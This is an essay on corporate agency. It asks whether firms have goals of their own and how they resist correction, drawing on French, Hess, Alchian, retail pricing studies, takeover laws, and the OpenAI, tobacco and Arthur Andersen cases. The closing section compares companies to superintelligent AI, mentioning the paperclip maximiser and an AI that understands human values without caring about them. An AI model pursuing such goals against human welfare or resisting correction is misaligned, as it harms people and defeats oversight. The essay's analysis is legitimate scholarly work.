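Economists usually model firms as maximising profit, so profit is the obvious goal to look for in a company. But a firm may look like a profit-maximiser because its board adopted that aim, because its managers and owners want money, or because unprofitable competitors have closed. The company has a goal of its own only if the aim is part of how it runs and could outlast the people who now benefit from it.

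### Where to look

The charter is the easiest evidence to get and usually the least useful. Founders of American companies commonly write that the company may carry on any lawful business, which leaves the choice of goals to whoever runs it. A narrower purpose, such as running a hospital for one region, is better evidence, but only if the officers have turned down profitable business outside it.

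The decision structure is more informative. In a supermarket chain, it includes who can approve a new shop, what figures they have to see first, who can overrule them and how bonuses are set. If a chain advertises low prices but rewards its purchasing staff for high profit margins, the bonus scheme is probably a better guide to what it will do than the advertising.

A spokesperson's promises are evidence of a company's goals if the company later acts on them. Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, discusses the letter that Samsung published in three American newspapers after recalling its Galaxy Note 7 phone. The executive Gregory Lee signed the letter, which admitted that "we" had fallen short of a promise on safety and quality. Altner points out that Lee may have had no part in designing the phone, and that customers sued Samsung, not him. The apology therefore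 makes more sense as the company's than as Lee's. The apology would be evidence of a safety goal if Samsung's engineers could later delay a phone with a doubtful battery, even when the sales department wanted it in the shops by Christmas.

A more doubtful case is the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, which pledged in 2019 that its members would look after all their stakeholders. Board Agenda's *Academic warns that good corporations are bad for democracy* (2021) reports law professor Joel Bakan's objection that companies profess social and environmental values while lobbying against the taxes governments need to act on those values. To test the pledge at one company, we could check whether the board adopted it and whether the company has since given anything up to keep it.

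The best evidence comes from cases where the company's stated aim conflicts with its members' interests. Suppose the chain's stated aim is long-term profit, but its regional managers earn a bonus for every shop they open, and one of them proposes a shop that would lose money. If the finance department regularly blocks such proposals, although nobody there gains by it, the stated aim has some influence on the company's decisions. If such shops keep opening, the managers' bonuses explain those decisions better than the stated aim does.

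### French's decision structure

Peter French uses the term "internal decision structure" for a company's chart of posts and its rules for recognising its own decisions. Suppose one director votes to buy a rival chain because he expects a higher salary, another because she dislikes the rival's owner, and a third because the board paper shows that the purchase will cut delivery costs. On French's account, the structure subordinates these private motives and combines the three votes into one corporate decision. If cutting delivery costs is established policy, the company bought its rival to cut them, even though only one director voted for that reason.

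An eliminativist would suspect that the delivery costs were a pretext, and one purchase can't show whether that is true. A second case would help, in which the same directors have similar private motives for a purchase that would raise delivery costs. If they approve it anyway, with a new justification, the policy was not guiding the company.

John Danley, an early critic of Peter French, objected that companies often don't make decisions the way their official structure suggests. This is a good reason to study a company's real structure as well as its official one. For example, if the finance director always calls the founder's brother before approving anything, an observer should count the brother as part of the company's decision-making structure.

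People can also follow a company's procedures and still misuse it. Altner argues that List and Pettit's theory cannot distinguish a company's own actions from those of rogue members who have hijacked it for their own ends. Two executives might, for example, get the board's approval for a contract with a firm they secretly own. French could answer that the contract violates established policy. This works if the company has such a policy and its auditors would cancel the contract if they found out. If everyone who could object is part of the scheme, it is hard to identify any goal the company has apart from theirs.

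French also inferred that companies are moral persons, which is a separate question. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* objects that this inference requires every intentional agent to be a moral agent, and offers chess computers as a counterexample. Kendy Hess, a philosopher who defends corporate agency, argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) that firms can have moral obligations without being conscious. Both positions are compatible with a company having goals.

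### Commitments that no member holds

French looks for a decision that somebody made by the proper procedure, but much of what companies do doesn't start with such a decision. Hess argues in *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (2014) that a company can acquire beliefs and desires in three ways. Members can openly reason their way to them, different people can each settle part of a question without discussing the whole, or a practice can develop as part of the company's culture.

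Suppose a supermarket chain's buyers switch to local suppliers because deliveries arrive sooner. The lawyers then write standard contracts for small farms, the marketing staff put farmers' photographs on the shelves, and the personnel office starts hiring people who know about farming. After ten years, a buyer who proposes importing apples in October meets objections from every department. The chain has in effect committed itself to local food, though nobody proposed this and some of the staff may think it silly.

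Hess's condition for such a commitment is that the members would not have acted as they did without it. They need not intend to act on it or even know about it. She contrasts this with List and Pettit's view that a group's attitudes depend on its members' preferences. On her view, the attitudes vary with what the members do, whatever they prefer. She counts people as members if their actions regularly shape the company's outlook and are shaped by it, whatever their title or pay. A contractor who has worked in the warehouse for years might qualify, while a shareholder who has forgotten about the shares presumably would not.

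This is probably closer to life in a large company than French's picture of directors voting, but it makes commitments harder to tell from habits. The apple buyers might simply be copying their predecessors, in which case habit would explain their purchases as well as a corporate desire for local food would. One way to tell is to see what happens when the usual method stops working. After a bad local harvest, a chain with a goal should look for other nearby growers or pay for cold storage, whereas a chain with only a habit might order from the usual farms and leave the shelves half empty.

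A change of leadership is also informative. Hess says that new chief executives change their companies, but gradually and with much negotiation over existing commitments. She compares imposing a belief that violates those commitments to brainwashing. This could make her account too easy to defend, since she could treat slow changes as the company changing its mind and fast ones as brainwashing. An observer should therefore decide beforehand what sort of change would show that the company never had the commitment.

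### Three sources of an apparent profit goal

A company can adopt profit as an aim through its decision structure. For example, the board might set a required rate of return, and the finance staff then reject projects that fall short of it. If the staff keep doing this after the original directors have left, and look for better projects when existing ones underperform, the aim belongs to the company in the relevant sense.

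A second possibility is that managers and owners use the company to make money for themselves. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* associates Milton Friedman with a long-standing view of corporate governance, in which executives act on behalf of the shareholders and owe it to them to increase profits. If executives do only this, the goal is the shareholders' rather than the company's. The legal scholars Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout reply that managers and the law don't really work this way. Shareholders may want different things, and managers may prefer a large staff or a quiet life to a higher dividend.

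Surviving firms can look as though they aim at maximum profit even if nobody is trying to maximize it. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the market keeps firms that make money and eliminates those that lose it, whatever their reasons for acting. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), he wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability."

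Alchian's example was a crowd of drivers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. If only one road has petrol stations, an economist can predict which road will still have traffic, because drivers on the other roads will run out of petrol. If the stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, though no driver has changed route.

The same thing can happen to prices. Imagine 300 small shops, of which 100 always add 10% to their costs, 100 add 20% and 100 add 30%. The average mark-up is 20%. Rents then rise, and every shop with a 10% mark-up closes. The average among the survivors is now 25%, so shopkeepers as a group appear to have responded sensibly to higher rents, but none has changed a price. Detecting this requires following individual shops over time instead of comparing averages.

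*One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both claim Alchian's paper as support. Economists can use his paper to defend maximisation as a predictive model, but that defence gives no reason to believe that any particular firm aims to maximise profit. Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists and spreads between firms, and that selection has little effect where competition is weak. For example, an inefficient shop with no rival for thirty miles may last for decades.

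The three sources make different predictions when something changes.

| What changes | The company has adopted the aim | Managers and owners have the aim | The market selects profitable firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs rise | The company looks for a way to restore its profit. | The people in charge do so if they stand to gain. | Each firm carries on as before, and those with unsuitable habits close. |
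| New managers and owners care less about profit | Staff and procedures keep pushing for profit until somebody formally changes the aim. | The company's conduct soon changes to suit them. | Nothing stops the change at first, but the company may fail later. |
| The board replaces profit with another aim | Budgets and projects follow the new aim. | People look for ways round it if it costs them money. | Firms whose new aim is too expensive disappear. |
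| A strong competitor leaves | The company goes on looking for profit. | Managers who prefer an easy life relax. | Wasteful firms survive for longer. |

Real companies often show a mixture of influences. The owners may have made the board adopt profit as its aim, and the market may have removed most companies whose boards did not. Where the aim came from matters less than whether it now guides the company's decisions when the owners' interests and the market don't.

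### A test case from American supermarkets

Pricing is a good place to look for departures from profit maximisation because researchers can observe prices and sales in thousands of shops. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their shops, even though customers and competitors vary widely from place to place.

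To estimate what this costs, DellaVigna and Gentzkow used sales data to work out how strongly customers in each shop respond to prices. Economists measure this by elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in price reduces sales by about 2%. For a shop with a constant elasticity e above 1 and a constant cost per item, and no need to worry about its rivals' reactions, the most profitable price is

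price = cost × e/(e − 1).

A chain might have two shops selling an item that costs it $1. If customers have a price elasticity of 2 in a rich suburb and 3 in a poorer town, the most profitable prices are $2.00 and $1.50. If each shop would sell 100 items at $1.50, these prices earn a total profit of $106.25. The best single price for both shops is about $1.68, which earns about $102.61. The chain therefore loses 3.4% of its profit by charging everyone the same.

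For real chains, DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that uniform pricing costs the median chain $16 million of profit a year compared with optimal prices. Their earlier version, *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2017), put the average loss at 7% of profits. It also found that uniform pricing significantly raises the prices poorer households pay relative to the rich, as in the example of the two shops.

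Chains come much closer to optimal with their average prices than with their prices at individual shops. Differences between chains broadly match the model of optimal prices, so chains with less price-sensitive customers tend to charge more overall. A chain seems to respond to its customers as a whole but hardly at all to those of a particular shop. This fits a company that pursues profit with a rather crude picture of its market. It also fits selection, because a chain would be in more trouble if its prices were wrong everywhere than if they were wrong only in some places.

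The estimate of lost profit could be too high if its benchmark ignores competition, because rivals might respond to a chain's local price cuts with cuts of their own. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* (2019) reports a Columbia Business School study of 11 million observations of digital camera sales in 1,600 local markets, covering two retailers with national prices and one with local prices. The researchers found that national pricing can be more profitable for a large chain, depending on the competition it faces. One possible reason is that a chain committed to a national price can't start a price war in one town. The study covers only three retailers and looks at cameras rather than groceries, so it doesn't show that supermarkets are right to charge uniform prices, but it does make the $16 million estimate less certain.

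### Imperfect profit-seeking and agency

Even if the estimate is correct, the chains could still be agents. A person can want to save money and still pay for a gym she never visits. If we assume that profit is a chain's only goal, then a chain that misses better prices fails Jørgensen and colleagues' best-response condition, but that shows only that it is not perfectly rational.

How to interpret the lost profit depends on why the chains accept it. In a 2017 draft, DellaVigna and Gentzkow considered advertising, tacit collusion and customers' sense of fairness as explanations, but found the most support for fixed managerial costs. If setting local prices would cost a chain $20 million a year in staff and software, giving up $16 million is rational. The published version highlights managerial inertia and concern for the brand's image. A chain that keeps uniform prices to protect its reputation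 may be giving up some profit now for another goal, or for profit later.

Inertia is the most interesting explanation here. The managers may never have worked out how much local prices would bring in, in which case the chain lacks a belief. Or they may know but find the change too much trouble, in which case they are putting their own interests first. If the board has seen reliable figures, has the software and has no other objection, but still nothing happens year after year, this is evidence against the chain aiming to maximize profit, though not against every other goal it might have. The same chain might react within a week when a competitor undercuts its advertised prices.

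The result also implies that a company's survival is poor evidence that it maximises anything. Chains can apparently give up millions of dollars a year and stay in business, as Alchian's remark about positive profits would lead us to expect.

### What makes a company a good agent

Companies may be better or worse agents depending on how people organise them. In *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure*, Kwok and Li (2026) judge corporate agents by three criteria from List and Pettit's theory. Epistemic quality is how well the company forms true beliefs. Incentive compatibility is whether its members have good reason to report honestly and do their part. Control is how decision-making power is distributed, including whether individuals keep a say in matters that especially concern them. Drawing on research in sociology and organisational studies, Kwok and Li argue that companies that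 do well on these criteria are egalitarian, and that this connection is not contingent.

The supermarket example suggests how such an argument could work. A shop's manager knows that customers are crossing the road for cheaper milk. If head office ignores reports from junior staff, the chain loses that information. If it punishes managers who bring bad news, they will stop reporting it. If managers have no say over prices, they can't fix the problem themselves. A more equal structure might help with all three.

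It is harder to see why a company would have to be egalitarian to work well as an agent. A retail chain could reward honest reports, let shop managers set the price of milk and still leave nearly all the pay and power with a few executives. Evidence that egalitarian firms work better would not show that unequal ones have to work badly. The criteria also rank companies as agents without establishing which of them are agents at all. A company whose frightened staff hide everything from the board may still be an agent, though a badly informed one.

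### Four companies

A company owned and run by one plumber, with no other staff, is not a group agent. It can own a van and sue a customer, but she forms every belief and makes every decision, so we can predict what the company will do at least as well by considering her alone. This could change if she hired six people and a manager. If they kept taking bookings and honouring her guarantees while she spent three months in hospital, the company would have started to have goals of its own.

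A shell company even more clearly lacks goals of its own, however elaborate its charter. Its directors may exist mainly on paper, and it has no staff who would notice if things went wrong. If a bank froze its one account, the person who set it up might respond, but nothing in the company itself would.

A large listed firm with a working board and staff is probably a group agent. Pettit points out that we can't identify a corporation with any class of members, as we can identify a club with its membership. The shareholders may change every day, most employees have no vote, and the directors own only part of the firm or none of it. Yet the firm's contracts and policies carry on, and people in one department rely on decisions made by people in another whom they have never met. We can be more confident that such a firm has fairly specific goals, such as keeping a product on sale or meeting a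 required rate of return, than that it aims for maximum profit. We can be less confident that a firm is a group agent if its founder holds most of the votes and regularly overrules everyone else, because the founder's own aims may explain just as much of the firm's behavior.

A loose franchise is probably not an agent as a whole, even if it contains several. Imagine forty bakeries that pay a small company to use its name and recipes. Each owner hires staff, sets prices and decides when to close. When flour becomes expensive, some owners raise prices, some make smaller loaves and two sell their bakeries. No common plan explains what the forty do. The company that owns the name may be an agent, and so may a bakery with several partners. The network would have a better claim to being an agent if the owners elected a council that could change the menu, spend a joint budget and expel a bakery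 that ignored its decisions.

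## Telling whether a group or its members resist correction

A company with goals of its own might keep pursuing them after someone with the right to stop it has tried to. Correction is an attempt to change a system's goals, stop it or replace its decision-makers, made by someone with the standing to do so. For a company, that could be its shareholders, its board, a regulator or a court. A company resists correction if something about it makes such an attempt less likely to succeed. Resistance isn't always bad, since a regulator may be wrong and the company may be right to appeal.

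Suppose a safety inspector orders a manufacturer to fit guards to all its cutting machines, and a year later there are still no guards. There are at least three possible explanations:

- Inertia: the order went to a manager who had left, and nobody else thought it was their job to deal with it.
- Self-protection: the plant managers hid accident reports, because stopping the machines would have cost them their bonuses.
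- Organised resistance: the company had set an output target that the guards would have put out of reach. Its lawyers therefore challenged the order, its engineers argued that the machines were exempt and its finance department paid for lobbying, all as part of their normal work.

The inspector has failed in each case, but only organised resistance would show that the company itself, rather than its members, resists correction, because such resistance works through the company's decision structure and serves the company's goal.

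### Three tests for organised resistance

One test is whether the resistance continues after the people involved are replaced. If new plant managers also hide accident reports but have the same bonus scheme as the old ones, this shows only that the scheme gives any manager a reason to hide them. A more informative test would put the new managers on a fixed salary and check whether they still hide the reports.

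Another test is whether members are personally worse off for resisting. A lawyer who keeps fighting the order when a settlement would have been better for her career is acting on more than self-interest. But a company can cover such losses by paying its executives' fines and legal fees, and people sometimes make sacrifices for reasons of their own, such as loyalty to a founder.

The last test is whether the resistance adapts to new forms of correction. If the inspector stops issuing orders and prosecutes instead, an inert company will do no more than before. Self-interested managers may well adapt, so adaptation rules out inertia but not managers protecting themselves.

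| Test | Inertia | Self-protection | Organised resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people arrive with nothing to lose | It may end if somebody takes on the job. | It ends. | It continues. |
| Resisting becomes costly for members | Nobody was making an effort anyway. | Members give in. | Members carry on because their roles require it. |
| The form of correction changes | Nothing new happens. | Those under threat find a new defence. | Several departments change their plans together. |

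### How to correct a company, and how it can fail

Shareholders can normally elect a new board, which can dismiss the chief executive. They have less power if the founder's shares carry extra votes. They also have less power if only a third of the directors face election each year, because replacing a majority then takes two elections. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, usually only its directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties.

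When shareholders fail to correct a company, a bidder can do so through a takeover, buying enough shares to gain control and replacing the managers. The usual defence is a poison pill, which Baker (2025) describes in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don’t Actually Do Much*. The company issues rights to every shareholder except the bidder, which dilutes the bidder's holding and makes the takeover too expensive.

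Regulators can issue orders, impose fines and withdraw licences. Companies can lobby for weaker rules, challenge them in court, or treat fines as a cost of doing business. If breaking a rule earns a company $10 million a year, and the regulator catches it one year in five and fines it $20 million each time, the fines average $4 million a year. A company that cared only about profit would keep breaking the rule.

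Making directors personally liable gives them a reason to obey, but American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Since 1986, Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has also let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and insurance covers much of the remaining liability.

A court or state can dissolve a company, but seldom does. Even when one does, the owners may be able to move the staff and machines to a new company and carry on, so ending the legal person does not always end the group.

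Formal powers can also fail when others control what the company needs. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that people who provide a start-up's money, computing power or knowledge can pressure the directors who formally control it. Even directors who care only about the public interest may give in if the company would otherwise fail.

### What managers did when takeovers became harder

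Strictly supervised firms probably differ from others in other ways too, so it is hard to tell from comparing them how managers respond to correction. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) avoids this problem by studying laws that 30 American states passed between 1985 and 1991. The laws made a bidder who bought a large stake without the board's prior approval wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Since many bidders relied on selling assets to pay for the takeover, this gave managers nearly a veto over such bids.

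Each law covered firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California. Both plants faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware firm gained protection when Delaware passed its law in 1988. The study used 224,188 yearly observations of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

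| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| White-collar wages | Up about 4% |
| Yearly chance that a firm closes or sells a plant | Down about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 9% |
| Yearly chance that a plant is new to the firm, built or bought | Down about 2 points, from an average of about 6.5% |
| Size of the firm | No significant change |
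| Productivity | Down by more than one percentile in the plant's industry |
| Return on capital | Down about 0.8 points, from an average of 21% |

Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager prefers a quiet life, avoiding both the unpleasantness of closing plants and the effort of starting new ones. Managers who wanted to build an empire would have opened more plants. Managers may have raised wages to avoid conflict with workers. Productivity fell most two years or more after the law, so the fall was probably not a temporary effect of investing in staff.

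If this is right, the study shows managers protecting themselves, with some inertia. Their behaviour changed when they had less to fear, whereas a firm with a robust profit goal would have kept closing bad plants. Giroud and Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that performance fell significantly only in industries with little competition, which suggests that competition can discipline managers even without the threat of a takeover.

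The origins of some of these laws look more like organised resistance. In July 1987, the investor Mesa Petroleum announced plans to buy a stake in Boeing, and within two weeks Washington State passed a law to protect the company. Executives at the bus company Greyhound practically wrote Arizona's law. *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2015) lists 49 such laws that at least 46 firms had promoted. The defence also adapted to a new situation, since a Supreme Court ruling in 1982 had effectively struck down an earlier set of state takeover laws. But the executives who lobbied were protecting their own jobs. Showing that the firms themselves resisted would take evidence from firms whose executives stood to gain from a takeover.

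### Objections to the takeover study

The study's results have become less certain since 2003. In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (2018), Karpoff and Wittry argue that a law's effect depends on what other protection a firm already had. Before the 1982 ruling, 38 states had laws that made takeovers very difficult. As a result, many firms that Bertrand and Mullainathan treated as unprotected before the later laws had been strongly protected for several years. Other firms had their own defences, and some had lobbied for the laws that covered them.

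In a simple comparison in Karpoff and Wittry's 2015 draft, the laws reduced return on assets, a measure of profitability, by 1.7 percentage points. After Karpoff and Wittry accounted for other laws, court rulings and lobbying, the estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant. But they found lower returns in firms covered by some other protections, including laws that authorised poison pills, so managers may still do worse when they feel safe. Karpoff and Wittry did not retest the results for wages or for plant openings and closures.

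Baker goes further and finds little evidence that the laws had any consistent effect on firms. He argues that this is because boards could already adopt a poison pill whenever a bidder appeared, so the laws added almost no protection. If he is right, the study compared firms whose managers were about equally protected from takeover, and it provides little evidence about how managers respond to correction.

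Bertrand and Mullainathan had reported weaknesses themselves. The rise in production workers' wages was not statistically significant when they compared only states that passed a law at some point, and the fall in return on capital almost disappeared when they allowed plants of different sizes to follow different trends. The results for plant openings and closures held up better in their checks. The study is therefore suggestive evidence of self-protection, but hardly any evidence that companies resist correction for the sake of their own goals.

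### OpenAI's board and its chief executive

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the public benefit. It later raised money through for-profit subsidiaries, in which investors and employees held stakes, but the nonprofit's board remained in charge. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission and had the authority to replace the chief executive.

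On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. By 20 November, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

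The letter looks more like shared agency, as in the rescue at the beach, than like a company defending its goal of building and selling AI quickly against directors who threatened that goal. The board was at the top of OpenAI's official decision structure, and the employees went around it. Someone who thinks the company itself was acting could reply that the staff and Microsoft evidently had a veto in OpenAI's real structure. Even so, they had no standing procedure for using it.

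*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers an explanation based on the members. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders, but had also given large stakes in its future profits to employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Microsoft had invested about $13 billion, and many employees were expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Both stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart, and OpenAI could not easily replace the employees' skills or Microsoft's computers.

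The equity explanation fits the facts well, but the letter does not prove it. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, because they believed in his plans, or because the board had hardly explained itself. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so threatening to leave risked little and fails the test of private costs. It would help to know whether recent recruits with little equity were as likely to sign as people with millions of dollars at stake.

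It is also unclear whether the board was trying to correct the company's goals. Helen Toner, a director who left, said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. But a law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the staff resisted a change of leader, and it is hard to say how they would have responded to a change in the company's goals.

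### OpenAI after the restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced plans to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a corporation have to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Critics understood that the nonprofit would lose control. In April 2025, a group that included three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan.

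OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 after talks with both attorneys general, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. According to the Japanese site Remember Who Did What, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Outside correction seems to have had some effect, since the nonprofit kept a power it had been about to lose.

The Foundation might not use this power against the company. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board, but not the company's, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for such an appointment in OpenAI's agreement with California. The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company. Its holdings were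 worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, tried to correct it by suing. He asked the court to remove Altman and reverse the restructuring. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that a jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that its mission had not changed, but the verdict did not settle this. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

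Altman has since said that OpenAI won't sell shares to the public in 2026 because its safety work should come first, as ynet (2026) reported in September. If the delay costs employees and investors money, it is some evidence that the mission influences the company. But OpenAI can still raise money privately, and by staying private it avoids answering to public shareholders. A better test would be whether the company carried out a decision by the Foundation that clearly lowered the value of everyone's shares. If it did, this would count against both organised resistance and the equity explanation.

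### Fifty years of resistance by tobacco companies

The OpenAI dispute lasted five days, which is too short to show whether resistance survives a change of people. The American tobacco companies resisted correction for about fifty years. In 2006, the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired since the 1950s to deceive the public about smoking. She found that they had denied that smoking caused disease and that nicotine was addictive, although their own research indicated otherwise, and had marketed "light" cigarettes as less harmful, knowing this was misleading.

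The conspiracy began in December 1953, when tobacco executives met at a New York hotel to discuss new evidence linking smoking to cancer. The next month, the companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, in which they called people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also set up a joint research committee, which helped them claim for decades that the question was still open.

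The tobacco case is the best evidence of organised resistance among these cases. The executives of 1953 were long gone by the time of the trial, but their successors kept to the same policy. The companies also adapted, answering medical research with research of their own, health worries with filters and low-tar brands, and lawsuits with a joint defence in which their lawyers helped decide which studies to fund.

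The test of private costs is harder to apply because successive executives had the same interests. Admitting the truth would have exposed their companies to ruinous lawsuits and lowered the value of their own shares. Liggett, the smallest of the main companies, broke with the others in 1997 and admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, as part of a deal to settle lawsuits that threatened to bankrupt it. This suggests that the companies kept to a common position only while it suited each of them, so the industry as a whole was probably not an agent even if each company was.

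The courts did not need to settle whether the companies themselves had intentions. When an appeals court upheld most of Kessler's findings in 2009, it doubted that adding up different employees' states of mind could establish a company's intent, and relied instead on evidence of what individual executives knew.

The companies also weakened the penalties. The government had asked for $280 billion of past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the law did not allow this. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, but they fought over the wording for so long that the first statements did not appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017.

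### The end of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. In the autumn of 2001, as regulators began asking questions, one of Andersen's lawyers reminded staff of the firm's policy on which documents to keep. Staff then destroyed large numbers of documents about Enron. Andersen collapsed within a year.

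Prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen itself with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a jury convicted it in June. The judge had told the jurors that they could convict the firm without agreeing on which employee had acted corruptly. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron.

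The staff used an official policy to destroy evidence, which looks organised. But they did so for only a few weeks, and the partners on the Enron account had their own reasons to worry, so the episode doesn't show that the firm would have kept resisting correction with different people in charge.

Andersen was easier to shut down than a tobacco company because its business depended on trust. Investors relied on its signature on a company's accounts, and clients began leaving before the verdict because that signature had lost its value. Smokers did not need to trust Philip Morris in the same way to keep buying its cigarettes. A group that depends on keeping its promises may therefore be easier to correct than one that does not.

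After the firm ended, its members could still work as accountants, and many partners moved to rivals and took clients with them. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the firm's conviction in May 2005 because the jury instructions had not properly required proof that anyone knew they were doing wrong, but by then too little of the firm was left to revive it.

### What the cases establish

These cases show that correction can fail even when no group agent resists it. At OpenAI, the board had full legal authority but lost to people who had strong reasons to act together and could do so for a few days. Anyone designing a way to correct a company therefore has to consider who can withhold staff, money or equipment, as well as who has the votes.

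The tobacco companies come closest to showing resistance that belongs to the company itself, because their resistance outlasted the people who started it and adapted to each new threat. But none of the cases provides good evidence that people kept resisting when giving in would have been better for them personally. Such evidence could come from a company whose executives could have gained from a settlement or takeover, but whose staff kept opposing it because company policy required them to.

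## Testing the claim that companies are already superintelligences

Several writers have suggested that companies are already superintelligences, systems that far outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking. A company that pursues one goal for fifty years, and outlasts most of the people who try to stop it, sounds rather like the dangerous machines of science fiction. The standard example of a dangerous superintelligence is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Some critics describe large firms in roughly the same way, with money in place of paperclips.

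The claim is that companies are agents, are far more intelligent than people, and have goals that conflict with human welfare. A large firm with a working board and staff probably is an agent, though profit may not be its only goal. Its wealth and power don't show that it is superintelligent, since rich and powerful organisations can still make decisions that any of their junior staff could have improved.

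### What people conclude from the comparison

*An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) makes an early and fairly modest version of the comparison. It argues that corporations fit a standard textbook's definition of an intelligent agent, because they take in information about their surroundings and act on it. Kuipers points out that Apple dismissed its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if the company and Jobs had been the same agent. This shows that Apple was more than Jobs, but not that it was more than the managers who dismissed him.

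Kuipers does not think companies are especially clever. In his view, they lack imagination and have to rely on people like Jobs for it. He considers the risk of a robot takeover very small and worries more that companies will use their wealth to influence politics in their own interests. He concludes that we need to work out what rights and responsibilities companies should have.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. He suspects that technologists find this plausible because their own companies pursue growth in the same way. He says companies lack insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. The people in charge presumably have insight, but the market doesn't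 reward them for using it. Chiang is therefore less worried about superintelligent AI than about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, called companies "slow AIs" in a keynote the same month. According to Boing Boing (2017), he used the past as a guide to the future, and thought that technology billionaires were projecting fears of their own businesses onto computers. The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people gave artificial agents a great deal of control over their lives when they created modern states and corporations, long before anyone built a computer.

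Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), accepts that the likeness between companies and AI is real. Facebook consists of people who know that its users enjoy seeing their friends in person, but it has no incentive to act on this. A future AI might likewise understand what people value without caring about it. Alexander denies that the likeness makes fears of AI absurd. He points out that stars have a lot in common with fusion power plants, but nobody would conclude from this that engineers will never build a fusion power plant.

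Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism, not AI. This is mostly true, but Chiang also says that fears about AI, though probably genuine, need not reflect a real threat, and the comparison with companies doesn't support that claim. If anything, someone who thinks companies do harm by pursuing one goal too hard has a reason to worry about a cleverer system that does the same.

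Companies have helped make people much richer and haven't killed everyone. This record gives us reason to hope that superintelligent AI will turn out equally well only if whatever restrains companies would also restrain the AI, which depends on how companies think and who works for them.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence thinks as a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds into a system that does far better than any of them. A quality superintelligence thinks better than people do, in the way that people think better than other animals.

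Of the kinds of superintelligence, companies come closest to the collective kind. AISafety.info, a site that introduces readers to AI safety, gives the examples of companies designing every part of a smartphone and selling coffee in thousands of places at once. But Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present human group, so no existing company qualifies under his definition.

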